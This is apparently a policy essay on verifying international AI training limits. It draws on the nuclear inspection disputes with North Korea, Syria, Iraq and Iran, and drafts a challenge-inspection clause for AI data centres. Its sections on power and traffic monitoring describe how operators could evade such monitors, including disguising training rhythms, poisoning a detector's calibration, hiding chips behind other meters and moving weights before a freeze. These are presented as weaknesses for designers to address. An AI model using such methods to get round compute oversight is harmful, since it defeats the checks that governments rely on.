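The IAEA's Board is a political body, not a court, and it has usually avoided having to infer what is inside a closed site. Its first big test was North Korea, which told the agency in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's samples suggested that North Korea had done so several times, so it might have had more plutonium than it had declared. US satellite photographs also showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to hold waste from this work.

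Inspectors could have analysed the waste at two North Korean sites to estimate how much plutonium the country had made. North Korea said the sites were military and refused entry. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency requested a special inspection, and its Board of Governors supported the request. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

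On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. It also said the agency was "not able to verify" that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material. The Board could make these findings without deciding how much plutonium North Korea had hidden or whether it was building a bomb. The refusal was more suspicious than most because the samples already contradicted North Korea's declaration, and inspectors might have resolved the contradiction at the closed sites.

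The special inspection never took place. North Korea's 2006 nuclear test makes the agency's suspicions look well founded, but it does not establish what was at the two sites in 1993.

The Board went further with Syria. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007, and Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the building had been a non-nuclear military site and the uranium came from Israeli missiles. It refused a return visit and would not open three other places that might have been connected to the site, saying they were military too.

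In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. The next month the agency's Board found, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, that Syria had built an undeclared reactor and was therefore in non-compliance. The finding was about the hidden activity itself, and the agency had much more evidence for it than Syria's refusal, including images of the building before the attack. But "very likely" is a lower standard than the International Court of Justice requires for the gravest charges.

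One of the three other places was worth visiting. The IAEA reported in 2025 that samples taken there in 2024 contained many particles of processed natural uranium.

The Board's June 2025 finding against Iran was closer to its finding against North Korea, because it relied on Iran's failure to cooperate. The "not able to verify" formula is weak because it can remain true for decades, whether the state is guilty or merely stubborn.

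### How much a refusal should raise suspicion

Bayes' rule can show when a refusal is strong evidence of a hidden violation. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have similar suspicions about 100 states, 30 of which are violators, and ask each for ordinary, unrestricted entry to a military site. If 90 percent of the violators refuse, and 60 percent of the 70 innocent states also refuse, because they want to protect their secrets, there will be 27 refusals from violators and 42 from innocent states. A refusal therefore raises the chance of a violation from 30 percent to about 39 percent (27 of 69).

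Now suppose the inspectors offer managed access, so that the state can protect unrelated secrets. Perhaps 80 percent of violators still refuse, but only 10 percent of innocent states do:

| Type of visit | Violators refusing | Innocent states refusing | Chance of a violation after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted entry | 27 of 30 | 42 of 70 | 39% |
| Entry that protects secrets | 24 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 77% |

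The fair offer of a protected visit makes a refusal much more informative. It also helps innocent states, since 63 of the 70 would let inspectors in on those terms, compared with 28 under the ordinary demand.

The protection has to be believable as well as fair. If 40 percent of innocent states refuse the protected visit because they expect inspectors to leak what they see, a refusal raises the chance of a violation to only about 46 percent. Britain had this worry in 1949. The Court had asked to see the orders only for its own use, but British lawyers expected judges from communist countries to pass them on. Iraq had a better reason for distrust, because the United States had spied on it through UNSCOM.

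Even 77 percent is far from certainty, and inspectors would usually need independent evidence to get there. Suppose they also have a satellite image that is ten times as likely to appear if there is a violation as if there is none. Together with the refusal of the protected visit, the image would raise the chance of a violation to about 97 percent. But the two pieces of evidence must be independent. If the image is the reason the inspectors started with a 30 percent suspicion, they cannot count it again.

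If a state closes five palaces because it fears for its leader's safety, inspectors learn almost nothing from the fifth refusal that they didn't learn from the first. They learn more by changing the offer, for instance by proposing a smaller team or a different route through the building. If a state rejects several offers, each of which deals with its objection to the last, an innocent explanation becomes less likely.

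### Iraq and the limits of inference

An adverse inference from a refusal can be badly wrong. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, so anyone who treated each of its refusals in the 1990s as further proof of hidden weapons would have become increasingly certain of something false.

Iraq had things to hide, such as old weapons records, but it did not have a large stock of weapons. When inspectors are refused entry to a room, they should ask exactly what they could have learned inside and draw no broader conclusion from the refusal.

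A refusal is less likely to be mistaken for proof of a hidden violation if there is a separate finding on each. In June 1996 the Security Council condemned Iraq's refusals without claiming to know what was in the buildings. Its 2002 definition of "material breach", by contrast, combined false declarations with failures to cooperate. That made it easier for governments to move from Iraq's poor cooperation to a war they defended largely by talking about weapons.

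When refusal and violation are separate findings, a violator will do better to refuse access if the penalty for refusing is much lighter than the penalty for a proven violation. British law deals with a similar problem in drink-driving cases. A suspected drunk driver who refuses to give a breath sample at the police station without a reasonable excuse commits an offence with much the same penalties as drink-driving, and the court does not have to decide whether the driver was drunk.

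An inspectorate's member governments could likewise suspend some of a state's benefits under an agreement until it opens the site. An innocent state could end the penalty by accepting a protected visit, and a guilty one would gain less by refusing. The penalty should also be reversible, because governments may later find that the site held nothing prohibited.

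## Finding out what an inspector would need to see at an AI site

Inspectors in Iraq and Iran looked for weapons, papers and uranium, whereas inspectors at an AI data centre would look for chips and evidence of how they had been used. Most proposed agreements on advanced AI would limit training, in which thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to produce a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which cap the number of arithmetic operations in a single training run, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27.

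Under such an agreement, inspectors would have three main questions:

| Question | What they would have to observe | What they might expose |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips does the site hold? | Racks, serial numbers and any room that could hold more chips | How much computing power a company or an army has |
| Are the chips training a model above the limit? | The chips' activity over time | Model weights, algorithms, users' data, military work |
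| Is there an undeclared cluster somewhere else? | Satellite images, electricity records, chip sales, suspicious buildings | The cluster's location, and unrelated secrets in the buildings searched |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The hardest question to answer safely is whether a chip is training a banned model or serving customers, because the chip looks the same either way. Inspectors could find out by reading the code and data, but they would then see almost every secret on the site.

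### Power and cooling are hard to hide

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at Colossus 2 can draw about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, but by November the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle had overtaken it, at about 1,037 megawatts.

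Epoch AI, a research group, makes these estimates from permits, company statements and satellite images, often by looking at the cooling equipment. About 80 percent of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 probably has between 680 and 1,320 megawatts. A government cannot prevent such estimates by keeping inspectors out. It also cannot quickly move the building, since the largest sites take a little under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

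Small AI sites are harder to identify by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in Nvidia H100 chips and allow about one kilowatt for each. A site with 10,000 chips needs about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers or large chillers look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

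In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if the threshold is roughly right, a violator could split a site the size of Colossus 2 into about 95 smaller sites that would be hard to find by satellite.

### Looking for small clusters on the grid

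Electricity records might reveal AI clusters that satellites miss. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied clusters as small as 16 H100s, the maximum size that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. A cluster with its own meter would stand out because it runs day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing. Sacramento's utility has flagged customers who averaged only 3.8 kilowatts.

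A careful violator would hide the chips behind a larger customer's electricity meter. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide 16 chips. Inspectors could visit some of these sites at random. The more hidden clusters there are, the better the chance of finding at least one, as with the uranium particles at Parchin.

A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 such clusters to finish within two years. Fewer than 3,000 visits a year would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 clusters, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance. In Parshall's worst case, the required visits rise to about 6,700 a year for the larger run and 40,000 for the smaller. The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

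These numbers are based on accurate meter readings and power from the grid, which are reasonable assumptions when a government is looking for a company that has broken the rules. A government hiding its own cluster could falsify the utility's records or run generators, so foreign inspectors would need their own meters. They would also ask to enter thousands of factories and offices that have ordinary secrets, and any of those visits could lead to a sensitive-site claim.

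In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to relying on finding secret buildings. This is practical because few companies make up the supply chain. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that many of its steps have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under export control have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. But factory records cannot show where previously sold chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. They think further work could reduce the number unaccounted for to roughly a million.

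### How long the evidence lasts

Iran closed its plant at Varamin in 2003, and inspectors still found uranium particles there in 2020. A training run leaves no such residue. Inspectors can detect one from its power use or data traffic while it is running, but afterwards they have mostly logs, code and the model itself to examine, and the operator can delete, rewrite or move all of these.

Moving them can take very little time. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the operator sends them elsewhere over a single 100-gigabit line:

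2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^11 bits per second = 160 seconds

By comparison, the four clerks in the Baghdad example needed 25 minutes to empty a building of 20 boxes.

If inspectors arrived five days after a request, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, they would probably still find a large collection of chips, but they could not reliably establish what the chips had been used for a month earlier. Instruments therefore have to be recording before a dispute begins, and a state could obstruct inspectors just by switching the instruments off. Inspectors would then lose track of how the chips were used, much as the IAEA lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's uranium.

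The length of gap that matters depends on the size of the site and the limit on training:

time to reach the limit = limit ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

Under Parshall's assumptions, each H100 performs about 800 trillion useful operations per second. A site with 10,000 chips would reach the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 operations, in about 35 hours, but would need about four years to reach 10^27. The IAEA's one-month target for detecting diverted uranium would therefore be much too slow for a limit of 10^24 and easily fast enough for one of 10^27.

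### Counting chips

Counting chips is the method closest to ready. Inspectors would walk through the halls, count the chips and leave cameras to watch for removals. Scher and Thiergart wrote that this could start immediately if governments gave access, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", although it takes a lot of labour. Inspectors would not need to log in to anything, so they would learn very little about models or users.

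At a very large site, inspectors could pick racks at random once they arrive and open only those. If the operator has misdescribed 2 percent of the racks, checking 150 gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that is misdescribed. The number of racks to check hardly changes with the size of the site, but the sample covers only racks on the operator's list. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warned that an operator might hide chips in secret rooms or in areas that supposedly contain none. Inspectors would therefore also have to look in rooms that the operator says have nothing to do with AI.

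*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes another option, which is to ask owners at short notice to send back particular chips. This tests whether the owner still has the chips, and no one has to enter the building, but it does not prove where the chips were. The method is new, whereas video walkthroughs directed by an auditor are relatively well established.

### Measuring power

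In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. A meter on the building's power supply might detect this rhythm without access to the computers.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test a method for detecting training from power use. It caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step, which hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required nearly twice as much computing, or more. But the method detects only a rhythm in power use, so other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger a detection.

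Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a check on real hardware, though only on one chip running a small model. The check compares the chip's electric current with earlier recordings of permitted work. It caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The check also had a serious weakness. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold, the check stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that it had failed. An operator could therefore hide that kind of training by running 90 seconds of training during the half-hour recording, so inspectors need to supervise that recording more than any other part of the process.

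Power readings are much less useful for showing how much computing took place. An operator can run the declared work at settings that save energy and use the saved energy for hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on an older Nvidia chip. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format. The figure fell to 5.9 percent when inspectors could re-run declared work and impose other restrictions. If the same margin applied at Colossus 2, the operator could still hide as much computing as a 56-megawatt data centre can do.

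Power data can also reveal secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions, and changes in a military cluster's power use might show when an operation was under way. A slow meter for the whole building exposes less than a fast probe on one chip. A sealed device could reduce the risk further by analysing the readings on site and reporting only alarms.

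### Fingerprinting traffic and repeating work

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposed a way to make computing evidence last longer. Their device would turn all the data entering and leaving a data centre into hashes. A hash is a short code that anyone with the data can recompute, but that does not reveal the data. The system would work as follows:

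1. The device sends the inspectors only the hashes. The operator can watch that line to check that nothing else gets out.
2. The operator keeps the original data.
3. Inspectors later choose some hashes, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. Computers there compare the data with the declared work without showing it to the inspectors.

If the operator has altered the data, the hash will not match, and if the operator has deleted it, there will be nothing to send. Either way, inspectors would know exactly which record was missing or false, which they could not learn from an empty filing cabinet. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one.

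The device would make it hard to send out the results of a hidden training run, but it would not prevent the run itself. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the building had no other cables and that nobody carried out a disk. In June 2026 the device was still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

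The most direct check is to rerun samples of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust and compare the results. Inspectors could then subtract the verified work from the total the chips could have done to see whether enough time was left for a banned run. Scher and Thiergart called the trusted facility "a tall order", because each side would have to believe that it could not leak. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, wrote that it still had to be built. They also wanted tests for code and data designed to fool the check. Until such problems are solved, they wrote, operators will probably be able to get around the monitoring devices.

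Baker and colleagues thought interviews and whistleblower programmes would need less preparation. Both depend on people agreeing to talk, though, and most of the Iraqis whom UNMOVIC asked for a private interview did not give one.

### Separating AI from military sites

The building that interested the IAEA at Parchin was in a complex that also made missile fuel. Scher and Thiergart suggest not putting AI data centres alongside sensitive military facilities, so that inspectors can reach the chips without passing unrelated secrets. A state would then have fewer innocent reasons to refuse a visit. Keeping the two apart costs little if planners choose the location with inspections in mind, but separating them is very expensive once a site the size of Colossus 2 is running.

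It does not help when the computing itself is secret. An army may use a cluster for intelligence analysis or war planning and hide the cluster's location for fear of attack. If all such clusters were exempt from inspection, as Iraq wanted for its palaces, a violator could train a banned model in one of them.

For a small classified cluster, inspectors may not need to see the work. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about four years to reach 10^26 operations, so under a limit that high, an occasional chip count could be enough. Under a limit of 10^24, the same cluster could exceed the limit in about 15 days. The count would also have to cover every classified cluster that could be connected to it, because Parshall's calculations suggest that scattered clusters can train one model together over one-gigabit links.

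If the cluster were larger or the limit lower, the army would have to accept more checks, such as sealed meters or repeat runs on its own premises under joint guard. It might reasonably refuse even a chip count, because a rival could learn from it how much computing power the army had and where to attack.

Chips that report their own location could reduce the second risk. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that answer signals from servers around the world, with the response times showing roughly where each chip is. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, and an army would have the motive and the skill to try. Inspectors therefore have no good way yet to verify a large classified cluster if its owner won't reveal either what it is used for or where it is.

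## Writing an access clause for an AI agreement

Of the eight published proposals for an AI agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven provide for on-site inspectors and six for challenge inspections of suspected sites. But the comparison covers only technical feasibility, not the disputes over sovereignty that did the most to undermine inspections in Iraq and Iran.

### What the published drafts provide

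A full treaty text appeared in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. A challenge inspection would work like this:

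- An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, approves the inspection by consensus.
- The state opens the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may inspect any people or vehicles that leave.
- The inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection both approve the inspectors.
- No country receives more than 20 of these inspections a year.

The consensus rule lets either power veto an inspection of its own sites. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of the text, *Article X*, which requires only a majority of the council. If the council had two members, a majority would still require both votes, so either member could still block an inspection.

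Scher and colleagues would allow lighter checks at data centres that matter to national security, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. They expect that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but they still want to verify that these sites do no banned work. They concede that different rules for different sites could look unfair.

The draft has no separate rule for a state that refuses entry, but two of its other provisions come close. Inspectors can refuse to approve a training run if the state does not show them enough of its data, and an operator must switch off a group of chips if nobody can verify what they are doing. In both cases uncertainty counts against the operator, which is a sound principle for refusals of entry too.

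Two other proposals are less detailed. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a narrower deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance, and a joint secretariat asks for managed access if it sees signs of a violation. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) studies 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties. It proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger a challenge automatically, because states tend not to accuse a violator backed by a great power.

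The clause below is an illustration and does not appear in any of these drafts. It combines some of their ideas with lessons from what went wrong in Iraq and Iran. Its deadlines are guesses that negotiators would have to test.

### No site exempt

> Every place that could hold more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, is open to inspection. A sensitive-site claim can limit how inspectors examine a place, but cannot prevent the inspection.

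Exempting military data centres would make an agreement easier to sign, but one exempt building drawing 100 megawatts would be enough for a serious violation. It could hold about 100,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Lighter checks for a class of sites are less dangerous than an exemption, provided that inspectors can still find out what they need to know there.

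Inspectors can sometimes check what they need to without entering a site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty did not let the Americans enter the factory, and they didn't need to, because they only wanted to know whether banned missiles were coming out. At a data centre, inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing, so they would need instruments inside as well as a guard at the gate.

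Votkinsk is also evidence against the objection that major powers will never accept such inspections, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted them at military plants while they had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. Today's governments are far from accepting anything similar. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but the commitments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention inspections. Within a week, the US president had turned down appeals for closer cooperation, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November the two leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither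 side has explained how that will work.

Daley explains that the two powers might want more if neither expects a small lead to become permanent, because both would then gain from early warning of what the other is doing. If one of them thinks it can win outright, it has no reason to let inspectors in, and no wording will change its mind. The objection is therefore correct for now. In the meantime, governments could try out the procedure on unclassified sites, where they would give up little. Scientists likewise spent two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring a nuclear test ban before the treaty existed.

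### A claim with reasons, within six hours

> Within six hours of the inspectors' first question, the state specifies which rooms, machines or data are secret, what kind of harm disclosure would do, and which form of inspection it could accept. A claim without these details has no effect.

Iraq only had to label a site sensitive. Under this clause, the state would have to say what access would expose, but it would not have to reveal the secret itself. "The code in hall 3 would show how a missile manoeuvres" is specific enough to work with, whereas "this is a military site" is too vague.

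Six hours is short, but a state can prepare because it already knows which of its data centres are classified. It could write most of the claim in advance and leave a sealed copy with the inspectorate. A longer limit would let officials consult more colleagues, but it would also give dishonest ones time to invent a story that fits the evidence. With a one-hour limit, most states would probably claim that everything was secret, to be safe.

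### A freeze that starts with the question

> From the first question, nobody removes chips or storage devices, changes the wiring or deletes records. Within one hour, the operator sends the inspectors hashes of all its logs.

The freeze has to start when inspectors first ask for an explanation. If it started only when they asked to enter, the state could clean up while it prepared its answer, as Iran did at Marivan. Scher and colleagues would give a state five days to clarify a concern, which is more than a third of the time a 100-megawatt site takes to reach 10^26 operations.

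The hashes would expose any later change to the logs, but a violator who kept false logs from the start would still pass this step.

It is harder to decide whether the chips should stop computing. An army may be using them to track submarines, and a rival could switch off its computers just by asking a question. But if the chips keep running, a banned training run keeps running too. A simple calculation can settle most cases:

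hours left = (limit − operations the site could already have done) ÷ operations per hour

The chips can keep running if the hours left exceed the time the procedure takes, and must pause otherwise. Under a limit of 10^26, a 100-megawatt site that started training four days ago has about 250 hours left, so it can keep running during a three-day procedure. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24, the same site could start training and exceed the limit in three and a half hours. An agreement with a limit that low would have to pause large classified sites whenever a serious question arose, and armies would be much less willing to sign it.

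### Substitutes, then entry

> The state may propose another way to answer the question. If the question is still unanswered after 72 hours, inspectors enter under managed access.

The right substitute depends on what the state says the chips are doing:

| What the state says | Substitute it could offer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The site has too few chips to matter | A chip count by inspectors whom both sides approve | Misses chips in rooms they do not see |
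| The chips only run finished models | Slow data links between groups of chips | Useless if the real work needs fast links |
| The chips do other large calculations | Re-running random samples of the work on the state's premises | Needs equipment that both sides trust |
| The work is too secret for any check | Switching the chips off, with power meters outside | Shows nothing about past work |

Limits on data links are the least familiar of these. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still produce text but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see any code.

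A state can choose an option from the menu, but the inspectors decide whether it has worked. They put their decision in writing and list any questions still unanswered. If the state made that decision itself, it could offer a chip count in response to a question about training, and then claim that it had cooperated.

The 24-hour limit in MIRI's draft would leave less time to hide evidence, but it would also leave little time to set up a repeat run, so more disputes would end with foreign inspectors inside a military building. With 72 hours, an innocent army would have a real chance to avoid that. The freeze matters more than the exact time limit, as long as the freeze holds.

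Even 72 hours may be ambitious. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a framework for auditing AI whose highest level combines short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's designers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### A panel that no state can block

> The inspection goes ahead unless eight of the eleven members of a standing panel vote to stop it. Members do not vote on cases that involve their own country.

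If the United States questions a Chinese site, nine members can vote, and eight of them would have to agree to stop the inspection. Neither China nor a single ally could block it. Any two of the nine could keep the inspection going, which protects it from diplomatic pressure but does little to guard against a frivolous request. The clause therefore also needs penalties for abuse.

The alternative is to let an alarm trigger the inspection without a human decision, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest. This removes the risk that someone will be bullied out of making an accusation, but false alarms could use up most of the inspection quota. If a country has 50 large data centres and the meters at each one raise a false alarm once in 1,000 days, there will be about 18 false alarms a year, and MIRI's quota is 20 inspections. An alarm should automatically start the questions and the freeze,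 but the panel should be free to stop an inspection once there is a good explanation.

### What happens after a refusal

> If the state still refuses after 72 hours, the steps below follow automatically. Each ends when the state accepts an inspection.

| Time after the deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|
| At once | The inspectorate records a refusal of access |
| 12 hours | The state must switch off the site's chips, and inspectors check from outside |
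| 7 days | Other members stop supplying the state with AI chips |
| 30 days | Other members may suspend trade benefits under the agreement |

Baker and colleagues mention that governments could define a state's refusal to cooperate as a breach of procedure, or presume that it hides a real violation. The clause does only the first, because the presumption would have been wrong about Iraq.

Switching off the chips is the most useful step because it lets an innocent state keep its secret. The army loses the use of its data centre but does not have to show anyone what it was for. The shutdown also stops any hidden training run. Inspectors could check compliance from the electricity supply, since 100,000 idle chips cannot draw 100 megawatts.

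A state that ignores this step would lose access to new chips. Belfield proposed making chip imports conditional on compliance. The supplying countries would stop deliveries themselves, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that as it could veto UN sanctions. This would work slowly because the state would keep the chips it already had, and it would work less well against China as Chinese factories improve. These steps won't force a great power to stay in the agreement if it is determined to leave, but they will give other governments a warning and some time.

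Automatic penalties could be misused. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that nobody can use the monitoring system to shut down a rival. The steps above are automatic because a state can reverse all of them within a day by accepting an inspection. Anything harder to undo, such as confiscating chips, should need a vote.

The clause does not authorise force. Scher and colleagues would authorise it as a last resort when there is credible evidence that a state is building superintelligence, and they argue that saying so openly makes the deterrent clearer. Even if that argument holds for proven violations, refusing to admit inspectors should not lead to an air strike, because governments that expected one would have a strong reason never to declare the site.

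### Keeping inspectors from spying

> Inspectors answer one written question. Raw data stays at the site under two locks, and the state can check every use of it. No government receives details of the building's layout, power supply or defences.

American intelligence used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq, so a promise of discretion will not be enough. Daley proposes a better standard, "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He doubts that anyone can yet guarantee this against a hostile government.

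His harder point is that harmless data can become revealing when combined. A series of honest yes-or-no answers may show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment, and records of broken chips may show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival can also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. The clause can reduce the leakage by limiting how many questions inspectors ask about one site and setting a date for both sides to destroy the raw data, but some information will still leak.

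MIRI's draft, by contrast, gives the United States and China unfiltered access to everything the treaty's technical body receives, although it requires inspectors to pass on only what is relevant. It also allows both governments to bomb AI hardware in an emergency, so a general in either country could reasonably regard the inspection files as a target list.

A state cannot hide a 100-megawatt building from satellites, so an inspection gives away little by revealing its location. Inspectors could give away much more by revealing which hall holds the important machines and where the backup generators are, but they rarely need to report either. A state that fears an attack should be able to insist that its own officers carry the instruments past those areas, as long as the inspectors choose which machines to check.

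Inspectors are another weak point, because someone who has just seen the inside of one company's data centre would be a valuable employee for its competitor. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The inspectorate should pay well enough to keep its staff and, for a few years after they leave, bar them from working for rivals of the companies they inspected.

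### Penalties for abusive requests

> A state that knowingly submits false evidence pays for the inspection and may not request another for two years. An inspection that finds nothing is not proof of abuse.

A hostile government could ask about the same base every month to disrupt its work. MIRI's limit of 20 inspections per country is meant to prevent this. Such limits are easy to understand but hard to agree on. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements, and that the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

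A limit on inspections of each country has another flaw under a panel like the one above, because governments friendly to a violator could use up the quota with harmless requests. Limiting how many requests each government may make would be safer. Automatic alarms should not count towards any government's limit.

The penalty should apply only to requests made in bad faith. If the agreement penalized governments whenever inspectors found nothing, governments would request an inspection only when they were already certain of a violation, and by then a training run might be over.

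### An invented dispute, hour by hour

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations and requires states to declare any run above 10^25. An army has a classified 100-megawatt data centre and has declared the building but not its purpose. Inspectors live outside the gate, and sealed instruments record the site's power use and hash the data going in and out.

For four days, the power readings have shown the regular pattern of a training run. In one version of the story, the army is simulating a new missile's flight, which produces a similar pattern. In the other, it is training a banned model and has already done 28 percent of the operations the limit allows.

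| Hour | Missile simulation | Hidden training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inspectors ask for an explanation and the freeze begins | The same |
| 1 | The army sends hashes of its logs | The army sends hashes of false logs |
| 6 | It says that the work would reveal a missile's design, and offers to repeat samples | It makes the same claim and the same offer |
| 24 | Inspectors choose 20 moments at random, and the army starts to re-run them | Inspectors choose 20 moments, and the army reports a technical fault |
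| 60 | All 20 results match the hashes | The army has repeated nothing and asks for another week |
| 72 | Inspectors close the case without seeing the code | Inspectors are due to enter, and the army refuses |
| 84 | The site works normally | The army must switch off the chips |

During the first day, inspectors cannot tell the honest army from the dishonest one. Both complain about foreign interference and give a detailed, believable reason. The inspectors learn something only when they choose which moments of the simulation to repeat, because the dishonest army would have to produce results from a simulation it never ran.

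The army could try to do both kinds of work. If training took only a tenth of the logged time, 20 random samples would have about a 12 percent chance of missing it. But at that rate the army would need nearly five months to reach the limit, and inspectors could repeat the check long before then.

By hour 72, the hidden run has reached about 48 percent of the limit and would cross it around hour 250, so inspectors have a week to spare. If the agreement had copied the JCPOA's 24-day period, inspectors would have been due almost two weeks after the run crossed the limit.

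The clause works much less well if the equipment for repeating secret work breaks down in an honest army's data centre too. This could happen, since no such equipment yet exists in a form that both sides would trust. Both armies would then reach hour 72 with the question unanswered. The honest one might let in a few inspectors to examine machines the inspectors chose, with an officer at the keyboard. But it might also expect a war and refuse. Its chips would then go dark at hour 84, like the cheating army's, and the inspectorate could record only that both had refused.

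The dishonest army could also send its half-trained model to another site in the minutes before the freeze. The recorder on the data line would show that a large file had left, but missile simulations also produce large files, so the transfer alone would prove little. Inspectors would have to ask for the data behind the recorded hash and search for a second site, and switching off the first site would no longer stop the training.

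The clause also would not catch an army that refuses access, shuts the building down and later reopens it with every disk replaced. Inspectors could tell from the hashes that the original records were missing. That would breach the freeze and be strong grounds for suspicion, but it would not prove what the chips had been doing.

### Signs that secrecy has become a hiding place

Each of the following has an innocent explanation, and an inspectorate should ask for it before drawing conclusions. If several appear at one site, or there is a pattern across a country, the inspectorate should take the matter to the panel quickly.

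- The state calls a whole category of sites secret and will not name the rooms or data that need protection.
- It rejects every form of inspection, including ones designed around its own objection.
- Its reason changes each time inspectors find a way to accommodate the last one.
- A growing share of the country's AI chips ends up in classified buildings after the agreement takes effect.
- The boundary of a military area expands to take in a civilian data centre.
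- Meters or cameras fail shortly before or after inspectors ask a question.
- Large data transfers, deliveries of new disks or building work begin between the question and the visit.
- The officials who decide what is secret also run the project that inspectors are asking about.
- The state promises access "when conditions allow" and will not say what those conditions are or who will judge them.
- A temporary restriction comes up for renewal and nobody can explain what it still protects.
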